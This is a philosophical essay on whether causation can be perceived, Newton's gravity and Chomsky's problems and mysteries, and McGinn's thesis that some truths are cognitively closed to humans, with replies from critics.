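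With the right hemisphere, J.W. judged 88 per cent of collisions causal when there was no gap, and 21 per cent when the gap was twice the width of a ball. With the left hemisphere, the figures were 41 and 53 per cent. V.P.'s right hemisphere was just as sensitive to delay. With it, she judged 96 per cent of collisions causal when there was no delay, and 6 per cent when the delay was 240 milliseconds. With her left hemisphere, the figures were 68 and 56 per cent. The students' answers did not depend on which side of the screen showed the collision.

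In a second task, two coloured switches moved, separately or together, and a box lit up or stayed dark. The participants had to work out which switch lit the box. Only the patients' left hemispheres could do this. In a simpler version, with the switches moving one at a time, J.W. was right 98 per cent of the time with the left hemisphere and 51 per cent with the right, which is no better than guessing.

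Roser and colleagues conclude that perceiving causation and inferring it are separate abilities. The patients' results show that someone can respond normally to collisions without being able to solve a simple causal puzzle. But they don't establish whether the right hemisphere detects causation or is only better at detecting small gaps and delays. Roser and colleagues themselves say that the left hemisphere cannot follow the finer details of fast movement. The study also included only two patients, and brain scans of healthy people watching collisions have shown activity in both hemispheres.

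### Seeing a push and feeling one

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought people could find examples of perceived causation without an experiment. Hume had challenged his readers to produce a case in which they could plainly perceive a cause at work. In *Causality and Determination*, Anscombe (1971) replied, "Nothing easier: is cutting, is drinking, is purring not 'efficacy'?" In her view, children learn to report that the dog made a funny noise the same way they learn to report that the cat is on the table, and they learn the general word "cause" later, after "push", "carry", "break" and many others.

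Anscombe argued that if we can see a billiard ball travel, we have no good reason to deny that we can see it push. Her argument answers the objection that we see only a knife move and then the bread separate, and infer the cutting. She replied that the same reasoning would imply that we never see billiard balls move, since by a strict enough standard we see only a round white patch in one place and then in another. Hume counted the motion of the balls as something people observe, and he needed to, because his constant conjunctions hold between physical events, not between patches in someone's visual field.

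This is a good reply to anyone who says that causes, by definition, can't be seen. But it doesn't show that a push looks different from a mere sequence of movements, because people also use perceptual language for things they infer. For example, someone might say they can see from an empty driveway that the neighbours are out.

Siegel (2007), in *How Can We Discover the Contents of Experience?*, explains why introspection will not settle the matter. Suppose someone sees a bowl of wax cherries and takes them for real. The bowl might look to her as if it contains cherries, or only as if it contains red, round things that she then believes are cherries. Both descriptions seem to fit her experience. She could have the same difficulty deciding whether one ball looks as if it pushes a second ball, or only as if it touches the second ball just before that ball moves.

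Siegel therefore proposes comparing two experiences that feel different and asking what best explains the difference. She has used this method to argue that visual experience can represent causation. A launch feels different from the same display with a long pause, but the pause alone could explain that. The adaptation experiments offer a better comparison, because the same ambiguous display can look like a collision before adaptation and like one disc passing another afterwards. The movements on the screen are identical, so they can't explain the change. A change in apparent depth might, but that explanation would have to account for why adapting to launches alters apparent depth and adapting to the control displays does not. Koksvik, in *Phenomenal Contrast*, argues that this form of argument fails in general.

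*Seeing Causes and Hearing Gestures* (Butterfill, 2009) defends the more modest claim that we see some causal interactions in the same sense that we hear speech. A sound can change gradually from "ba" to "pa", but listeners hear one or the other, with a fairly sharp boundary. White's ratings changed gradually with delay, but they were averages, and averaging the ratings of 50 people with sharp boundaries in different places would also produce a gradual curve.

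Causation may seem easier to perceive by touch than by sight. A person leaning on a stuck door feels resistance as well as movement, and a person hit by a ball feels the blow. The philosopher David Armstrong wrote in 1962 that touch makes us immediately aware of objects making things happen to our bodies. He did not think at the time that this refuted Hume, but he later argued that it counted against the regularity theory, because nobody could be directly aware of a regularity that extends across the whole universe.

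Beebee argues that being able to observe causation doesn't show that it is independent of regularities. The example of money supports her view. A shopper can see a banknote on the counter, even though its being a banknote depends on a central bank she can't see. Similarly, a push that someone feels might be a push partly because of what happens elsewhere when similar things collide.

People can also feel pressure without its usual cause. For example, they can go on feeling a tight hat for a while after taking it off. Felt effort does give people information about force that sight does not. But Hume's point about the will also applies here, because people need experience to know whether a given effort will open a door.

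### What causal impressions can tell us

There is strong evidence that people have causal impressions. The launching effect persists across different equipment, viewers and questions, and the adaptation experiments are good evidence that vision contributes to it directly. Hume was wrong if he meant that a collision never looks like more than two movements in succession. But most of the experimental evidence concerns objects that move when something touches them, so it would not support a claim to see one person infect another, which Anscombe herself treated as a hypothesis rather than an observation.

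These impressions are probably often right about whether one thing moved another, because most events outside a laboratory that look like collisions are collisions. The launching experiments didn't test how often people are right about real objects, since they measured only what people saw in artificial displays. In those displays, the impression that one square moved the other was always wrong, because the red square would have set off at the same moment even if Michotte had painted out the black line.

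The impression also misrepresents the physics of a collision. By Newton's third law, the two balls exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so the red one stops the black one as much as the black one moves the red one. Viewers see the influence go only one way, and they judge that the black square exerts more force. White adds that in ordinary collisions the striking object does not stop dead, and the struck object usually moves off more slowly than the striking object was moving. Real collisions therefore never quite match the standard display, even though the display gives a strong impression of causing.

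None of the evidence shows that causal impressions reveal why an effect must follow. A follower of Hume can point out that people have these impressions when they watch squares on a display, even though nothing collides or passes from one square to the other. Having the impression therefore can't amount to grasping a necessary tie between them. An opponent may reply that people may still perceive a tie in real collisions, even if a display can fool them. That is a fair defence of the claim that people see causation, but it doesn't establish that they see necessity.

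The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that people might perceive a causal connection between two events without being able to predict the second from the first. But Beebee points out in Hume's defense that they would still need past experience to know what the next billiard ball would do.

Anscombe thought that an effect comes from its cause, and that whether it had to come is a separate question, so she did not claim to see necessity either. A person who falls ill after her only contact with someone who had the illness can know that she caught it from him, even though her doctor could not have predicted whether she would. Similarly, someone may see one billiard ball push another without seeing whether the second ball could have stayed where it was.

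## Gravity and the standard of an intelligible mechanism

In the seventeenth century, many scientists accepted the mechanical philosophy, the view that the physical world is a machine in which one body can affect another only by touching it. They thought that understanding an event meant tracing the series of contacts that produced it. Newton's law of gravity did not meet this standard. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that science then gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories.

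### The demand for contact

The mechanical philosophers wanted to replace explanations they thought explained nothing. Their opponents said a stone falls because it moves to its natural place, and that some things affect each other through hidden "sympathies". A clock can be explained without such ideas, because anyone who opens it can follow the motion from wheel to wheel. Hill (2014), in *Noam Chomsky's Critique of Materialism*, gives pushing, resisting, deflecting and dividing as examples of what these philosophers allowed a body to do. They ruled out attraction because it did not follow from their idea of a body as something solid that takes up space and moves.

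According to Chomsky's *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), Galileo counted a theory as intelligible only if people could "duplicate" what it described with suitable devices. This test is too easy in one way, because engineers can duplicate a neural network without knowing what its parts do. A clockmaker, by contrast, knows what each wheel is for because he put it there.

The test also led Galileo to reject a correct idea about the tides. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), Chomsky mentions that Galileo dismissed traditional theories of the tides because no device could reproduce them. Some of those theories correctly said that the Moon influences the sea. Galileo wrongly thought that the Earth's motion makes the sea slosh about, like water in a moving barge.

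The mechanical philosophers would have been satisfied with much of how a toilet cistern works, because the float, arm and valve act on one another by contact. But the water runs into the bowl only because it has weight, and they wanted to explain weight by pushes too. Descartes believed that matter fills all of space. He thought that fine matter whirls around the Earth and pushes heavier things down, and that a larger whirlpool carries the planets around the Sun.

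### Newton's law

In the *Principia* (1687), Newton argued that every piece of matter attracts every other. In modern notation, the force between two bodies is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a fixed number. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

Newton checked the law against the Moon. An object dropped near the ground falls 4.9 metres in the first second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so gravity there should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker, and the Moon should fall about 1.4 millimetres in a second. It never gets closer to the ground because it is also moving sideways, but the size of its orbit and the time it takes to go round show that its path bends towards the Earth by 1.4 millimetres each second.

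The calculation works without any information about what lies between the Earth and the Moon. Comets, meanwhile, were evidence against Descartes's whirlpools. They cross the solar system in all directions, and some travel the opposite way to the planets, which would be very hard in a whirlpool strong enough to carry Jupiter.

Newton's friend Nicolas Fatio de Duillier had a better mechanical theory. In 1690 he proposed that tiny particles fly through space in every direction. They hit a single body equally from all sides, but two bodies shield each other, so fewer particles hit their facing sides and the particles hitting their far sides push them together. The shielding decreases with the square of the distance, as Newton's law requires. Like Watson's scheme for making proteins, Fatio's theory was easy to follow but false. The particles would slow the planets down, and James Clerk Maxwell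 argued in the nineteenth century that they would make everything they hit extremely hot.

### What Newton, Locke and Hume concluded

Early in 1693, Newton exchanged letters with Richard Bentley, a clergyman who was preparing his lectures against atheism for publication. In January, Newton asked Bentley not to credit him with the view that gravity is essential to matter, since he did "not pretend to know" its cause. Bentley replied, in a letter the Newton Project has published, that "inanimate brute matter" could not affect other matter without contact unless there was "a divine impression". In February, Newton repeated most of this sentence in a letter to Bentley but replaced the divine impression with the mediation of something "not material". He added that the idea of one body acting on another through a vacuum, with nothing to convey the action, was "so great an absurdity" that no competent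 thinker could believe it.

Newton called it absurd that bodies could attract each other with nothing in between. His law does not require that, so he was not admitting that his own theory was absurd. He went on to say that some agent must cause gravity, and he left his readers to consider whether that agent was material.

John Locke wrote in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that bodies act "by impulse, and nothing else", but Newton's book changed his mind. *Locke's Metaphysics and Newtonian Metaphysics* (Downing, 2014) quotes his later view that matter attracts matter "by ways inconceivable to me", and that God had therefore given bodies powers "above what can be derived from our idea of body". Locke promised to correct the *Essay*. Leibniz complained that such powers let miracles into physics. He thought that a person who knew a body's nature must be able to clearly conceive anything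 it does naturally.

Downing argues that Leibniz misread Locke. On her reading, Locke thought that matter has a nature people do not fully understand, not that God had attached an arbitrary power to it. Locke already had other reasons to think that people's understanding of matter was incomplete, since the mechanical philosophy could not explain why the parts of a solid body hold together, or even how one body passes its motion to another when they collide.

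Hume wrote in his *History of England* that Newton had exposed the faults of the mechanical philosophy and so returned nature's ultimate secrets "to that obscurity, in which they ever did and ever will remain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Newtonianism and Anti-Newtonianism* (2007) points out that Newton was less pessimistic than Hume, because he treated the cause of gravity as a question for further research.

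Hume also had a different reason for his conclusion. He thought gravity and the communication of motion by impact were both probably among the most basic principles people will ever discover. Locke could at least conceive of bodies acting by impact, even if he could not explain it. Hume thought nobody can see why a billiard ball must move when another hits it, so gravity only made it obvious that people had never understood why bodies move each other.

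### Chomsky's problems and mysteries

Chomsky thinks the demand for contact came from common sense, which he takes to be largely innate. The experiments on launching give this some support, since by six months infants seem to distinguish an immediate launch from a delayed one. But contact is not essential to the impression of one thing moving another. White's students still tended to report launching when a small gap separated the squares.

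Newton's law showed that the world is not intelligible by the standard of common sense. Scientists took a long time to accept this. Thomas Kuhn, whom Chomsky quotes, says that Newton's physics took 40 years to replace Descartes's firmly even in British universities, and that some of the best physicists of the eighteenth century kept looking for a mechanical cause of gravity. In 1865 the historian Friedrich Lange wrote that people had become so used to the idea of forces that they "no longer find any difficulty" in action through empty space. Nobody had found a mechanical cause by then, and Chomsky concludes that the hard problems of Newton's day were "not solved; rather abandoned".

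Scientists kept the aim of finding theories that people can understand. A physicist can state Newton's law, derive the orbits of the planets from it, and compare them with observations. In Chomsky's view, this gives her an intelligible theory of a world that is not intelligible to her. She has representational access to gravity but no imaginative understanding of it.

Chomsky explains this outcome by the limits of human cognition. A rat will never learn to run a maze that requires a right turn at every prime number, however long it trains, because it cannot form the concept of a prime. *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* makes a similar point about the body, whose design allows people to run but also prevents them from flying. Chomsky sees no reason why thinking should be different. For any creature, some questions are "problems", which it can solve, and others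 are "mysteries", which it cannot. A mystery for rats may be a problem for humans, and some other intelligence might easily solve what humans cannot. McGinn's argument about consciousness starts from a similar idea.

Human minds plausibly have limits of this kind, but we can't infer from this which questions lie beyond them, and gravity is a doubtful example. The rat fails in its maze, whereas people have used the theory of gravity to predict eclipses centuries ahead and land a spacecraft on a comet. Even if people are missing something, they can form the concepts that the theory needs.

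Abandoning a question also doesn't show that nobody can answer it. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Black advised his colleagues to accept chemical affinity, the tendency of some substances to combine, as a first principle that they could not explain any more than Newton could explain gravity. Chomsky cites this as good advice, and chemistry did well by following it. But physicists eventually explained why substances combine, after quantum mechanics changed physics in the 1920s. Something similar happened with gravity.

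### General relativity

In Newton's theory, if something moved the Sun, the pull on the Earth would change immediately, although light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to arrive. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) removed this instantaneous action at a distance. In his theory, matter and energy curve spacetime, the combination of space and time. The curvature at each place depends on the matter there and on the curvature right next to it, so a change spreads outward at the speed of light. In 2017, detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars about 130 million light years away, and a flash of gamma rays from the same collision arrived less than two seconds later.

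In this theory, a planet follows the straightest possible path through curved spacetime. Two people who start at different points on the equator and walk straight north get closer together until they meet at the pole. They meet because the Earth's surface is curved, even though nothing pulls them towards each other.

General relativity therefore provides much of what Newton wanted in his letter to Bentley, something between two bodies that conveys the action from one to the other. It does not restore the mechanical philosophy, because spacetime is not a body and does not push anything. It also raises the new question of why matter curves spacetime at all. Einstein's equation gives the amount of curvature but no further mechanism that produces it.

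Chomsky would probably answer that Einstein replaced one intelligible theory with a better one, and that the world the new theory describes is even further from common sense. The comparison with the two walkers helps a little, but it leaves out time, and the curvature that makes an apple fall is mostly curvature in time. A clock runs faster the higher it is, by about one second in 300 million years for each metre of height. Few people can see intuitively why this makes apples fall, even if they can follow the mathematics.

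This would be a fair answer to anyone who thinks Einstein made gravity intuitive, but it implies that the puzzle had two parts. The first was how gravity gets from the Sun to the Earth, which physicists have solved. The second was why the most basic law holds, which remains open in any theory that ends in a basic law, including one in which everything happens by contact.

### Whether training can make gravity intelligible

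In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2005) argue that standards of intelligibility in science depend on context and can change over time. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* (2018), de Regt argues that a theory is intelligible to scientists who have the skills to use it fruitfully. One sign of such skill is recognising what a theory implies without an exact calculation. For example, someone trained in Newton's theory can tell at once that a comet will speed up as it approaches the Sun.

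De Regt does not think this lowers the standard. According to the review *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that science aims at correct explanations and that scientists need intelligible theories to construct them.

The history of physics after Newton supports de Regt's claim that standards change. In 1758 the physicist Roger Boscovich argued that bodies never really touch, because a repulsive force keeps them apart at very short distances. Newton's critics had wanted to explain attraction by contact, but Boscovich explained apparent contact by a force acting at a distance.

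Chomsky could reply that de Regt is describing intelligible theories, which Chomsky never denied people have. Lange's remark suggests that physicists got used to attraction without coming to understand it. Newton is the best evidence for this reply. Nobody was more skilled at using his theory, yet he could not conceive of bodies attracting each other with nothing in between. Huygens could also follow the mathematics and accepted that the planets' attraction to the Sun weakens with the square of the distance, but he called Newton's principle of attraction absurd.

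These cases show that people can be skilled with a theory without finding the world it describes intelligible. But Chomsky has to explain why an innate sense that pushes are obvious should count as understanding the world, when a trained sense that attraction is obvious counts only as habit. He can't say common sense is more accurate, because he thinks Newton refuted it. So his claim that the world is unintelligible means only that it doesn't work the way people naturally expect. That may well be true, but it is much weaker than saying people cannot understand how the world works.

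Chomsky could add that no amount of training will let people understand everything. In reply to the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks that scientific progress has no limit, Chomsky points out that English has infinitely many sentences but does not include Greek. Similarly, people could keep finding better explanations forever and still never reach certain ones. This is a good reply to Deutsch, but it gives no reason to think that gravity is something people will never understand.

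### Whether to ask for more than a successful theory

Perhaps Newton's critics were wrong to want more than a law that worked. Newton sometimes defended himself this way, writing in the second edition of the *Principia* that "it is enough that gravity does really exist" and follows the laws he had given. In 1927 Bertrand Russell called worries about action at a distance "little more than a prejudice". He wrote that people would call a world of billiard balls intelligible only because it would never surprise them enough to make them realise they did not understand it. In 1930 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physics aims only to provide a way of looking at the world's fundamental laws that makes their consistency obvious, rather than pictures of the world.

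Chomsky accepts most of this as an account of science. In *The Mysteries of Nature*, he says that a theory is justified by the depth of its explanations and the evidence for it, not by whether people can conceive of the world it describes. He would probably answer that people can have good reasons to stop asking a question they haven't answered. Russell's remark about billiard balls even helps his case, because it implies that people would not understand a world in which objects affected each other only by pushing.

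Whether anything is left to understand depends on what causation is. If causal facts depend entirely on the pattern of particular facts, as Lewis held, there is no further connection between cause and effect to discover, and Chomsky's mystery would be only a feeling that something is missing. If there are hidden powers, something does remain unknown, but it is unknown in collisions as much as in gravity.

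Still, it is sometimes reasonable to ask for more than a successful theory. In 1900 Newton's law was one of the most successful in science. Its main known failure in the solar system was that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Einstein looked for a new theory largely because instantaneous attraction conflicted with his 1905 discovery that no influence can travel faster than light. His new theory also accounted for Mercury's orbit.

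Einstein was asking for something that a better theory could provide and observations could check. So were the scientists who looked for Descartes's whirlpools or Fatio's particles, although the evidence went against them. The request becomes unreasonable when someone rejects every possible theory of gravity because none feels like a push.

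## The argument that some truths are closed to the human mind

Chomsky's rat cannot solve a maze based on prime numbers because it cannot form the concept of a prime number. Colin McGinn thinks that people fail to understand consciousness for a similar reason. Brain states cause conscious experiences, such as a toothache or the sight of something yellow, but nobody can explain how brain cells do this. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) argued that an explanation exists, and is probably quite ordinary, but that nobody will ever find it.

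### What closure means

McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property *P* if and only if it cannot grasp *P* using its "concept-forming procedures". He calls it closed to a theory if it cannot understand the theory using the same procedures.

The definition is about types of mind, so someone who has never studied chemistry is not closed to it, because other people with the same type of mind have learned it. The "concept-forming procedures" are the ways a mind gets new ideas, such as perception or analogy. "Cannot" means that more time or effort would not help. McGinn compares humanity to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but the comparison is imperfect because children's ability to understand develops as they grow up.

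Being unable to perceive something is not enough for closure. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but physicists have a good theory of it. McGinn imagines a "Humean mind" that could not form such a theory, because all its ideas are copies of impressions, as Hume thought ours were. Such a mind could notice that the pressure in a sealed tank of gas rises with the temperature, and it could wonder why. But it could never arrive at our explanation, that the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder, because it has no impression of a molecule to copy.

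Closure is a relation between a property and a kind of mind. McGinn writes in *Mysterianism Revisited*, a list of the main claims of his position, that "mysteries of nature are facts of human psychology." The fact that a property is closed to some minds therefore gives no reason to think it is unreal or miraculous. Monkeys cannot conceive of electrons, for example, but electrons exist.

A property can be closed to the human mind without being complicated. McGinn suspects that consciousness is simpler than language, since it evolved earlier and many more animals have it. Bigger brains would not help our descendants if they still formed concepts the way we do. A very different kind of mind might find the problem easy, just as people find arithmetic easy although armadillos cannot do it at all. McGinn leaves open whether such a mind is possible.

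### The analogy with other animals

McGinn's general reason for expecting closure somewhere is an analogy:

1. Rats are closed to some things that monkeys grasp, and monkeys are closed to some things that people grasp, such as the concept of an electron.
2. This is because minds, like bodies, are products of evolution, and each kind suits some tasks better than others.
3. Human minds are products of evolution too.
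4. So human minds are probably closed to something.

McGinn wrote that complete openness "should not be expected" of humans, but he did not think the analogy could show which questions are closed. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares this analogy with an argument by Thomas Reid. Reid noticed that some other planets have moons and get light from the sun, as the Earth does, and inferred that they might have life too. These similarities were a reason to take the idea seriously, but they gave astronomers little help in deciding where to look.

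An analogy also needs a relevant similarity. In Demircioglu's example, having a cover the same colour as a good book's does not make a book worth reading. A shared origin in evolution does seem relevant. Natural selection favoured minds that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of them could also grasp every truth about the universe. But people have understood things far beyond what survival required, such as quantum mechanics, so a mind's origin does not closely determine its limits.

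In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a book by McGinn, Dennett (1991) accepted that some things may be beyond human understanding but found the example of the monkey unimpressive. A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons any more than it can understand the answers: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People do understand the questions about consciousness, so Dennett asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands some question but can never understand the answer.

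The Humean mind is an imaginary creature that can understand a question but not its answer. Children are often in the same position, though usually not for long. McGinn also says that a man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and that no human can conceive of what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. Dennett replied that McGinn had assumed this without arguing for it.

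Dennett also thought language makes a great difference, because English has infinitely many sentences and people can in principle understand all of them. In a 1996 passage that Demircioglu quotes, Dennett imagined a library of every possible book. One of those books must contain the best short statement in English of the solution to the problem of consciousness, and he asked why people could not understand it. One answer is that the best statement in English might still be a bad one. The library must also contain the best account of quantum mechanics in words of one syllable, and that account may not be much use to anyone. Another answer is that following a sentence's grammar is not the same as understanding it. A ten-year-old can parse "spacetime is curved" without knowing what it means.

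The philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further in 2003, calling it "a conceptual truth" (as quoted by Demircioglu) that nobody can formulate a problem without being able to formulate its solution, because understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers. This is plausible for a question like "Who ate the cake?", since anyone who understands it knows that the answer will be a person and can list the candidates. It is less plausible for a question that asks for an explanation. Eighteenth-century chemists understood the question of why substances combine, but they could not have listed the eventual answer among the possibilities, because they had no concept of an electron.

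Kriegel could reply that those chemists were able to acquire the concept, as later chemists did. But he and McGinn disagree about whether human minds can always acquire the concepts they need, and analyzing the word "question" cannot settle that. Kriegel also seems inconsistent on this point, since he wrote that "There can be problems whose solution evades us".

Demircioglu defends the analogy by separating linguistic from non-linguistic closure. Closure is linguistic if a mind must understand questions about a property before it can grasp the property, and non-linguistic if it need not. A hippopotamus, for example, cannot think that today is Tuesday, plausibly because it has no language in which to name the days. But Dennett himself accepted that a chimpanzee may readily grasp things that a dog cannot. Neither animal can put a question into words, so a lack of language does not explain the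 difference. If a mind can be closed to a property for some other reason, gaining a language may not enable it to grasp that property.

Demircioglu grants, for the sake of argument, that people can understand questions about any property, because understanding a question takes so little. Someone who asks what physicists mean by "space-time" has understood a question about spacetime, and may know nothing else about it.

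This is a good answer to the claim that language guarantees openness, but it does not give the example Dennett asked for. The lack of an example matters because the animals in the analogy have no idea what they are missing, so the analogy best supports the existence of truths no human will ever wonder about. People have wondered about consciousness for centuries, and the analogy gives much less reason to think that a mind could ask a question but not grasp the answer.

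### The argument about consciousness

McGinn therefore needed a more specific argument. In outline, it goes:

1. The brain has some natural property, *P*, that explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People can look for *P* only by introspection, by perceiving the brain, or by inference from what these reveal.
3. Introspection does not reveal *P*.
4. Perception of the brain does not reveal *P*.
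5. No inference from what they reveal leads to *P*.
6. So human minds are closed to *P*.

McGinn supports premise 1 by comparing consciousness with life. Life came from lifeless matter without a miracle, so some natural process must account for it, and he thinks the same must be true of consciousness. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out a difference in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review in the London Review of Books. Living things can eat, heal and reproduce, so a theory of life has to explain how matter could do those things. But it is not clear that anything a creature can do requires consciousness, so it is hard even to say what a theory of consciousness would have to explain.

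Fodor also asked how an explanation that only God could understand would differ from no explanation at all. McGinn can answer that an explanation can be true even if humans cannot understand it, but this shows only that such an explanation is possible. In *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, Işıkgil (2017) reports Demircioglu's argument that McGinn's reasons for closure contradict his claim that a natural solution exists, but denies that they do. The two are at least in tension, because the more of nature McGinn rules out as an explanation of consciousness, the less reason he leaves for believing that the explanation is natural.

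Premise 3 is hard to deny. A person with a toothache can attend to the pain as closely as she likes without learning that it depends on nerve cells. Aristotle thought that people feel with the heart, and he did not discover his mistake through introspection.

Premise 4 starts from the fact that a surgeon who looks at a patient's brain sees its colour, shape and texture, but not the patient's pain. McGinn then claims that nobody could ever see anything in a brain that would make consciousness intelligible. He argues that the senses present things as laid out in space, and that no arrangement of things in space could explain an experience. He invites readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and expects them to fail. Their failure would be weak evidence for his claim, because what people can imagine depends on the theories they already know.

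McGinn accepts that scientists often discover things that nobody can perceive, so his argument depends mostly on premise 5. He gives two reasons for it. First, people form concepts of unobservable things by extending what they observe, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object, and extending what they see in a brain would not bring them any closer to consciousness. Second, physical facts need only physical explanations, so someone explaining what she observes in the brain will never have to introduce consciousness or the property that explains it.

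The claim about extending what we observe does not fit physics very well. Physicists took the concept of curved spacetime from mathematics, and it is not a small version of anything people see. McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on perception or introspection, and he uses this to describe a mind, perhaps God's, that could solve the problem by thinking about brains the way we think about numbers. But people already use mathematical concepts to think about physical things, so they may have more ways of looking for *P* than premise 2 allows.

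McGinn's point about physical explanations holds only for someone who studies nothing but the brain. Researchers can also ask people what they experience, and look for a theory that explains both the brain and the reports. For example, patients with blindsight have a blind area in their field of view because of damage to the visual part of the brain. Dennett describes how, if an experimenter prompts them to guess which of two very different things is in that area, they sometimes guess well above chance while denying that they see anything. A theory that covers these patients has to explain why they lack the experience as well as how they guess better than chance.

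McGinn would probably reply that such research finds only correlations. But he also denies that the link between brain and mind seems mysterious only because we know one by perception and the other by introspection. He says we can understand a connection between two things even when we need a different faculty for each, such as touch for one and sight for the other. If so, he needs a reason why an inference from perception and introspection together must fail. His main reason is that concepts drawn from either source could never explain the link, which is close to what he set out to prove.

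McGinn also argues that people could not understand a general theory of how brains produce consciousness. Such a theory would explain bats' experiences, and he thinks understanding it would require grasping what those experiences are like, which he believes nobody can do. Even if he is right that nobody can grasp this, his argument does not rule out a theory of human consciousness that people could understand.

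Dennett thought that scientists were already developing the missing concepts. McGinn's book had said that an explanation would need concepts somewhere between how experience feels and the physical hardware of the brain. Dennett called this "an excellent description" of the concepts cognitive scientists use when they treat the mind as software. For instance, saying that a program puts names in alphabetical order describes neither the computer's wiring nor anyone's experience. Fodor agreed in the London Review of Books that computation could explain how a brain reasons, but he did not think it could explain how a brain could be conscious. Researchers still have no agreed theory of consciousness 35 years later, so Dennett was probably too confident, though this does not make McGinn right.

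### Telling a closed question from an unsolved one

If we knew that a question was closed to the human mind, we could stop working on it. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* (de Léon, 1995) suggests that people might set some problems aside this way without solving them. But if we wrongly judged a question to be closed, we would give up on something we could have understood.

Long failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that the human mind cannot solve it. McGinn calls such failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and Fodor remarks that problems which seemed intractable have "been known to turn inside out when somebody has a good idea".

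Arguments from principle have also gone wrong. In 1891 the biologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo after its first division, and each cell grew into a small but complete larva. He came to believe that no machine could do this, since cutting a machine in half does not produce two working machines, and concluded that something non-physical must guide development. Biologists now know that each cell carries the instructions for the whole body and develops according to signals from its neighbours, a mechanism that Driesch's argument failed to rule out because he had not imagined it.

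Still, people have sometimes proved that a method will never solve a problem. For more than 2,000 years, mathematicians looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such way exists. These tools can produce only lengths that can be calculated from the starting lengths using arithmetic and square roots, and dividing a 60-degree angle into three requires a length that can't be calculated this way. Anyone allowed to put two marks on the ruler can divide the angle, so the proof rules out a particular set of procedures, not all of geometry.

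A similar proof that a question is closed to humans would require a complete list of the ways people can form concepts, and a description of the answer precise enough to show that none of them leads to it. McGinn's argument has this form, but his list seems incomplete, and he can describe *P* only as whatever it is about the brain that explains consciousness. Wantzel could also use algebra, which does not share the limits of a ruler and compass, while people who study the limits of human concepts have only human concepts to work with.

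McGinn can talk about a property that nobody can grasp without contradicting himself, because people can refer to things they do not understand. *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re* (McGinn, 2021) gives the example of apes that know the Sun by sight but have no concept of the centre of the solar system. The paper adds that there could also be things that humans can neither encounter nor conceive of, and that nobody could give an example of one. Nobody would mistake truths about such things, if there are any, for unsolved problems.

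The claim that some truths are closed to humans therefore has much better support than the claim that any particular truth is. The general claim depends only on the analogy with animals and the lack of any reason to think that human minds are the exception, and even Dennett accepted that it could be true. I think it is likely, although nobody can say how many such truths there are or whether they matter to us. The claim about consciousness depends on every premise of McGinn's argument, and at least two are doubtful.

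McGinn (1993) begins *Problems in Philosophy* by saying that philosophical theses can often expect "only to be taken seriously". His thesis about consciousness deserves to be taken seriously, but it does not justify his claim in 2000 that human intelligence "will never unravel" the mystery (quoted in Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*).

Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his reasons do not apply to neural networks. In 1993 he argued that people understand things by seeing how parts combine according to rules, and that conscious states are not combinations of parts of the brain in this sense. A neural network consists entirely of parts that combine according to known rules. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), which quotes McGinn, disputes that such a limit on understanding would amount to closure. The analogy with animals is more general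 than McGinn's argument, and it leaves open the possibility that a network uses concepts that people could never form.

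## Whether tools, notation and teamwork remove the limit

McGinn argued that nobody will find the explanation of consciousness, because human minds cannot form the concepts it requires. The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that he confused being unable to find a theory with being unable to make intuitive sense of it. In their view, his evidence shows at most that people would find the correct theory baffling, but they might still discover, test and use it.

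### Having a theory and seeing how it works

A tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Sliding a square at right angles to all its sides makes a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to its length, width and height, makes a tesseract. Nobody can picture that direction, but it is easy to count the tesseract's parts. It has 16 corners, 8 from the cube's starting position and 8 from its final position. It has 32 edges, 12 from each position and 8 traced by the corners as the cube moves.

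| Shape with sides of length 1 | Corners | Edges | Square faces | Longest diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 4 | 1 | √2, or about 1.41 |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | √3, or about 1.73 |
| Tesseract | 16 | 32 | 24 | √4, or 2 |

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) uses the tesseract to distinguish representational access, which depends on how well a theory fits the world, from imaginative understanding, which depends on how well it fits the mind. Mathematicians have representational access to the tesseract because they can state and use an accurate theory of it, but they probably lack imaginative understanding because they cannot picture it.

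Quantum mechanics is a harder case. Suppose a physicist fires electrons at a barrier with two slits. For each slit, the theory gives a number called an amplitude, which can be negative. Squaring it gives the probability that an electron will land at a certain spot when only that slit is open. (In the full theory, amplitudes are complex numbers.) If the amplitude is 0.1 for the left slit and −0.1 for the right, then 1 electron in 100 lands on the spot when either slit is open alone. When both are open, the physicist adds the amplitudes before squaring. The total is 0, so opening the second slit stops electrons from landing there.

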